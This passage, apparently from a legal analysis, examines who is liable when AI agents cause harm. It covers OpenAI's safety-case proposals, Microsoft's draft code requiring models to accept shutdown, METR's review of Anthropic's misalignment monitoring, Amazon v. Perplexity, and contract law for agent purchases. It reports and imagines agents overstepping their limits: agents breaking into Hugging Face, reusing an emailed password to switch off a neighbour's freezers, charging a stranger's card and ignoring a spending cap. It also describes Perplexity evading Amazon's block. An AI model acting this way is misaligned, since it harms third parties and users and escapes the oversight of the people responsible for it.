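OpenAI has drawn this conclusion itself. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, an organised argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI conceded that it could not yet make one as rigorous as those industries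 do, because each new level of capability brings complexity that no one designed. The proposal is quite different from Montgomery's advice and from what Altman told the Commerce Committee about approval before release, although requiring documentation is a weaker measure than requiring a licence.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of proposals to governments, acknowledges that no one had instructed the company's agents to target Hugging Face and that the agents had moved beyond their intended boundaries. It asks governments to require developers, firms that host models, deployers and users to secure the systems they control.

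That principle is a more precise version of Altman's answer to Durbin. Under it, responsibility for the break-in would fall on OpenAI, which alone controlled the test. But a developer could also use the principle against a victim, because the victim controlled the system that the agents got into. In the freezer case, the cold store's careless password could have reduced its award for this reason. How fair that is depends on how capable the attacking agent is. A small business can reasonably be expected to take basic security precautions, but not to withstand an agent built by a frontier laboratory.

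### Insiders at Microsoft

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised (*Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, The Next Web). He also wanted an authorised person to be able to stop a model mid-task.

An insider, in computer security, is someone with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor. Security staff give even trusted insiders only the access they need and keep records of what they do. Simple tools don't need these precautions, so comparing AI to an insider is hard to reconcile with the control claim. Limiting access and keeping records would also be good practice for the Fresno wholesaler whose agent could read its whole email archive.

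It also places most of the work on the customer. The company that deploys the model decides what access to give it, and if things go wrong, a vendor could argue that the customer failed to supervise the model as an insider. Microsoft sells AI systems to such customers, so Nadella's advice could support a new version of the user-responsibility claim, one that accepts the model may misbehave. An employer can at least interview an employee and check her references, but a customer can learn little about how a model behaves except from its developer. The comparison therefore works only if developers disclose their test results.

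A month earlier, Microsoft had published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and completing a task. It requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

The British roboticists of 2010 insisted on rules for people and rejected Asimov's rules for robots, whereas Microsoft's draft sets rules for the models. That isn't necessarily a philosophical change, because Microsoft has to train the models to follow the rules and so remains responsible. But a tool wouldn't need a rule requiring it to accept being switched off, and the second rule addresses exactly what OpenAI's agents did. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revision to guide development from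 2027, so for now the draft is evidence only of how Microsoft wants its models to behave.

If Microsoft adopts the code, it may have supplied a specification, which Matthias thought learning machines lacked. American product law holds a maker strictly liable when a product departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. A person harmed by a model that evaded a shutdown could argue that the model had departed from its design in this way. Microsoft would answer that the rule is meant for the rare defective unit, such as a bottle that leaves the factory cracked, whereas every copy of a model is identical. A court might well agree and treat the problem as a design defect, which is harder to prove.

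### METR's review of Anthropic

Most of these statements are companies' accounts of themselves. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) is an outside check on one such account. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had concluded that as of July 2026 there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues something other than what its developers intended.

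METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples omitted from the public version also led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

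This comes closer to testing the control claim than anything Altman or Montgomery told the Senate. Models that misbehave pose a low risk because their capabilities are limited, not because training has made them safe. Those capabilities are growing quickly, so an assurance that depends on their limits needs renewing with every release. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR see material that made it look worse, but the public, including potential plaintiffs, had only the more flattering version.

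### What a court could do with the statements

In an extended version of the hotel group example, the vendor has also published a safety report admitting that its agents sometimes go beyond their instructions. One night the agent closes a dispute by moving a $2,300 bill to the card of a former guest who had stayed in the same room. The charge leaves her overdrawn, and she misses a rent payment before she gets the money back. Each of the vendor's three documents would be useful to both sides.

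| The vendor's document | Use against the vendor | Use by the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Sales page: the agent works like the group's best clerk | The hotel relied on a promise about performance | It was sales talk that no buyer takes literally |
| Terms of use: the customer must review every action | The vendor expected errors and knew the reviews were unrealistic | The hotel broke the contract and caused its own loss |
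| Safety report: agents sometimes exceed their instructions | The vendor foresaw this type of error | The hotel knew of the risk and accepted it |

The vendor's defences all concern the hotel. The guest bought nothing from the vendor, agreed to no terms and had no reason to read a safety report about software she had never heard of. Her easiest claim is against the hotel, which took her money without permission and cannot excuse itself by blaming its clerk, whether that clerk is a person or software. The hotel will then try to recover its costs from the vendor, and whether it succeeds will probably depend on their contract.

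The vendor is most honest in the safety report, which is also the most useful of the three documents for proving that it could foresee the harm. This gives vendors a reason not to investigate, since one that never did would have less to explain. The rule in negligence cases about safety improvements made after an accident exists partly to keep fear of lawsuits from discouraging them, but it doesn't protect a report written before the accident. Lawyers may therefore advise companies to put less in writing, and some presumably already do. The reporting duties in California's SB 53 limit that option for the largest developers, but a vendor of billing agents for hotels is unlikely to be one of them.

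## AI agents that act for a user: Amazon v. Perplexity and the law of delegated action

The hotel group's billing agent was an invented example, but consumers can now subscribe to real agents. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, for more expensive subscriptions in September 2026 and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, using any accounts the user connects.

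OpenAI had promised closer supervision for an agent it released in 2025. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, the company told users "you're always in control" and said the agent asks for permission before "taking actions of consequence". Workday had made much the same promise to employers. By July 2026 OpenAI was selling an agent that could work on one assignment for hours while the user approved "certain actions", according to Android Authority. OpenAI has to choose which actions need approval, because asking about every click would make the agent useless, and never asking would leave the user with no control beyond her original instruction.

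*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from the independent evaluator METR, introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which gives some idea of how much work can fit between one instruction and the next. The researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and work out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview on the podcast AXRP, gives a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The model could therefore finish about half the tasks that take a skilled person that long, though it might need much less time itself.

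In November 2026 METR reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

Most of these tasks involve software and have answers that someone can check, so the figures can't be applied directly to shopping or travel. A model also fails half the time on tasks at its time horizon, and the horizon measures ability rather than obedience to instructions. But a job that would take a skilled person 27 hours contains hundreds of small choices, and nobody who delegates it wants to approve them all.

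### Comet in Amazon's store

The first big American lawsuit over this kind of delegation concerns online shopping. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. According to the appeals court, as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), when a user asks for an item on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The Assistant uses the same links, buttons and forms as a person, as Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains, so a shop doesn't have to build anything for it.

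*Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), by Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba, gives the company's account of the dispute. In late 2024 Perplexity was buying goods for customers through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself, and it stopped when Amazon objected. In August 2025 Amazon found Comet's agent working inside customers' own accounts while presenting itself as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon blocked the agent, and within 24 hours, according to Kaba, Perplexity released a new version that got around the block. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that Perplexity had declined to use a user-agent string, text identifying the software, that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent.

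Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law from 1986, and its California counterpart. In the complaint, quoted in MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025), Amazon called Perplexity an intruder whose trespass "involves code rather than a lockpick".

Amazon and Perplexity described the Assistant in incompatible ways. Amazon saw it as a service run by another business, like a food delivery app or an online travel agency, which should identify itself and respect a shop's decision not to take part. Perplexity argued that only its users had accessed Amazon (SiliconANGLE, 2026). On this view, the Assistant is the customer's tool and may access whatever the customer may access.

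Companies in the earlier disputes mostly called their products tools to avoid a duty, but Perplexity did so to claim a right to operate in Amazon's store after Amazon had told it to stop. In Perplexity's argument, that right belongs to the customer and passes through the tool to the company that made it.

Physical shops suggest arguments for both sides. A customer can take a calculator into a department store without asking, but the store can turn away a personal shopper it has banned, even if he buys only what she wants. The Assistant resembles the calculator in that it works in the customer's own browser and account, so Amazon's comparison with delivery apps fits what Perplexity did in 2024 better than it fits the Assistant. But it also resembles the personal shopper, because it can't navigate Amazon's site without Perplexity's servers, whereas a calculator works without its manufacturer's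 help.

Amazon's reasons were also mixed. Kaba cited reports that attackers could hijack Comet through a malicious link or a phishing email. A browser that can be hijacked doesn't reliably do what its user intends, so this evidence counts against the control claim. But Kaba also complained that the agent skipped Amazon's shopping experience, in which the company has a commercial interest. If a shop can identify agents for security reasons, it can also use that ability to block them for competitive advantage.

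### "A tool, not a person"

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. She ordered Perplexity to stay out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and to destroy its copies of Amazon's data. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended her order about a week later.

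Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the same appeals court held that a company broke the anti-hacking law by continuing to enter Facebook users' accounts, with their consent, after Facebook had told it to stop. Civil liberties groups supported Perplexity, including the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, whose brief Mozilla also signed. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then went in, and said that much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy. Another judge, John Hinderaker, asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The judges' remarks come from a news report carried by Stockopedia.

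On 4 August the court cancelled the injunction. The judges wrote that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Only a person can break the anti-hacking law by accessing a computer. The judges concluded that the person who accessed Amazon was the user, from her own computer, and that Amazon was therefore unlikely to win its claim against Perplexity.

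The first step, that the Assistant is not a person, is hard to dispute, but it rules out only the Assistant. Perplexity is a corporation, and the definition the judges cited counts corporations as persons. To exclude Perplexity too, the judges had to rely on how the connection worked. On the evidence before them, only users' computers were in contact with Amazon. That fact mattered more to the result than the description of the Assistant as "a tool, not a person."

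The judges were also cautious because the anti-hacking law is a criminal statute as well as a basis for lawsuits, and courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. If using a forbidden agent counted as hacking, ordinary shoppers could be committing crimes. The court also thought an injunction would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and it found Amazon's evidence of security risks weak. Bristows' *Agentic AI* raises the question of whether the judges would have been as relaxed if they had heard the case after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

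The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does. A company that cites the ruling after its agent has harmed a stranger will be relying on it for a question the judges declined to decide.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the agent "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). If Amazon can show that those servers contacted its store directly, the ruling will lose its factual basis. The lawsuit continues in the district court,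 where Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law.

### The customer inherits the dispute

Wu, a lawyer writing in a Harvard technology law journal, points out that the ruling depends on where the agent runs, and that agents are moving to their providers' servers. OpenAI's 2025 agent, for example, used its own virtual computer instead of the user's laptop. A customer who asks Comet for a desk lamp accesses Amazon herself, but if she asks an agent running on the developer's machines, the developer may be the one accessing Amazon. The law firm Wilson Sonsini has already advised companies that run agents to avoid connecting their own systems directly to other people's websites.

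Where the agent runs matters somewhat, because a company that logs in from its own machines may hold thousands of customers' passwords in one place, where a single breach could expose them all. But Amazon's main complaint was that it couldn't identify or refuse the agent, and moving the agent from a server to a laptop doesn't change that.

The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, expects courts to look closely at how much a provider does for its users, and to treat it as the responsible party once it passes a threshold that is not yet clear. Goldman also asks what the ruling means for users. If it was the users who accessed Amazon, then they also broke its rules, and the court said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

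In September, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon's popup, which Constantin quotes, told people that an unauthorised agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Treating the agent as a tool therefore gave customers a right under the hacking law, but also made them responsible under the contract. A shopper is much less able than Perplexity to argue with Amazon about what an agent may do, and she has more to lose if Amazon closes her account.

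### Contracts nobody reviewed

Contract law dealt with programs that buy things long before today's conversational AI agents existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every American state except New York has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person's review. Under the Act, two such programs can make a binding contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or read the terms.

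The drafters justified this by calling an electronic agent a tool. Their official comment says the person who uses a tool is responsible for the results because the tool has "no independent volition of its own". The drafters were more careful than most people who have since called AI a tool, because they allowed that programs might one day act autonomously instead of just automatically, and left courts to adapt if that happens.

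Treating a program as an instrument binds its user more tightly than treating it as a legal agent would. A principal can sometimes escape a deal by showing that her human agent had no authority to make it and that the other side had no good reason to think otherwise. An order placed through an instrument counts as the user's own, as if she had typed it, so the question of authority does not arise.

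In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on automated contracting, which has no force until a country enacts it. Under the model law, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to take it. But the other party can't rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

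### The $900 ticket

Suppose a user tells her AI agent to book a trip to Denver this weekend for under $500. The cheap fares sell out while the agent is comparing hotels, and it buys a non-refundable seat for $900 with her connected credit card. US airlines generally have to let customers back out of a booking within 24 hours, but only if the flight is at least a week away, and hers leaves in three days.

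The airline has the strongest position because its website showed the price and accepted an order in her name. The American statute lets an individual undo certain mistakes she makes when dealing with another party's program, if that program gave her no chance to correct them. But here her own program made the mistake, and it clicked through a confirmation page. General contract law sometimes excuses a one-sided mistake that the other party had reason to notice, but $900 is not an unusual price for a late flight.

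She would probably lose under the UNCITRAL model law too. She could argue that she never expected her agent to ignore a clear limit, but the airline didn't know about it. The result could change if her agent had asked the airline's sales program for fares "under $500" and that program had sold it the $900 seat, because the airline would then have a record of her limit.

In September 2025, Google proposed a technical way to show sellers the limits a user has set on an agent. Its Agent Payments Protocol records the user's instructions in a digitally signed "mandate" that the seller and a payment company can check. A seller that accepts $900 under a mandate for $500 would struggle to claim it didn't know the limit. The protocol wouldn't help a customer who gives vague instructions, though, and agents are most useful to people who don't want to spell everything out.

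Her bank is unlikely to help. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but it defines unauthorised use as use by another *person* without real or apparent authority. If her agent is a tool, she used the card herself. If the bank compares the agent to a human assistant, she gave that assistant her card, which looks like authority. The description that gave Comet's users access to Amazon would therefore make her liable for the charge.

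That leaves the developer, whose program didn't follow an explicit instruction. Its terms of use probably disclaim liability for such losses or cap it at a few months' fees. Negligence and product liability usually don't cover a purely financial loss. A statute like California's AB 316 would stop the developer from blaming the agent's autonomy, but the tuner's claim would probably fail before autonomy came up. Her best hope is a specific promise, such as an advertisement that the agent stays within spending limits.

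She also has little reason to sue. If she takes the flight, she has spent $400 more than her limit, and if she stays at home, she loses $900. But if the developer's agents make 100,000 bookings a day and one in a thousand overspends by $400, customers lose $40,000 a day. A payment card that declines anything above the user's limit would prevent nearly all of that. The developer can build this once for all its customers, whereas each customer would have to discover the problem for herself.

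### Judging the agent by what it did

Ayres and Balkin describe AI systems as risky agents without intentions. Their approach holds people responsible without treating the systems as passive. They treat the people and companies that use AI as its principals, and argue that replacing a human helper with a program should not lower anyone's duty of care. A court would compare what the program did with an objective standard, such as the conduct of a reasonable person, and would not have to determine the program's intent.

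This would help the cold store whose freezers the wholesaler's agent switched off. No reasonable clerk, told to reduce the electricity bill, would log in to the neighbour's control system with a password from an old email. If the court judges the agent by that standard and holds the wholesaler liable for it as it would for a clerk, the wholesaler owes $80,000, even if nobody there could have foreseen the break-in.

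Choosing the standard is harder for tasks that programs do better than people on average. An agent might book ten thousand trips with fewer mistakes than any travel clerk, then make one that no clerk would make. It would seem careless if judged by that booking alone, but excellent if judged by its whole record. The European expert group proposed comparing machines with each other once they outperform people, which would probably excuse the bad booking.

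Objective standards are also a poor substitute for intent in criminal law. Suppose a user asks the Assistant to find a cheaper charger, and it guesses a password and enters another shop's staff system. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, this might count as the user's access, but neither she nor Perplexity intended it. It could be fair to make one of them pay for the damage, but convicting one of them of hacking would require an intention that nobody had, which is why Hinderaker's question was a good one.

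In *Holding AI Accountable* (2024), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues for dealing with harm from AI through existing tort doctrines, which Lior thinks give courts most of what they need. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), an earlier article by Lior, proposes an analogy with vicarious liability. The person or company in the employer's position would be strictly liable for harm the system causes, and the system would not need to become a legal person. Judges could apply this approach now, drawing on a century of cases about employees.

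Those cases also contain the best defence, which is that an employer isn't liable when an employee pursues a venture of his own. Buying an expensive ticket would count as part of the job the tuner assigned, even though it does the job badly. The wholesaler would argue that breaking into a cold store was not part of the job. Courts decide partly by asking whom the employee was trying to serve, and an agent that breaks in to save its user money is arguably still serving her. But applying that test to an AI agent means considering its purposes, which Ayres and Balkin wanted to leave out.

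A more awkward problem is deciding who the employer would be. A wholesaler can buy insurance and decide what its agent may access, but a student paying $20 a month for a Dot can do much less. Holding her strictly liable for everything it does would come close to the user-responsibility claim, even though the theory behind it is quite different. Representative Trahan's draft bill would instead make developers strictly liable, though they could fairly object that they don't choose which accounts a customer connects. Under the Future of Life Institute's model bill, the cold store could collect the whole $80,000 from either company, which helps a victim who can't tell which one made the mistake.

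None of this helps the tuner much, because she is both the AI agent's principal and the person it harmed. She would do better if a court treated the developer, rather than its program, as her agent in law, as Judge Lin treated Workday as the employers' agent. An agent in law must follow instructions, so a travel agency that spends $900 when its client said $500 normally has to cover the loss. Developers will reply that they never agreed to be anybody's agent and never read her instruction. They also have a commercial reason to resist. If Perplexity were the shopper's agent in law, Amazon could say that Perplexity itself was entering its store.
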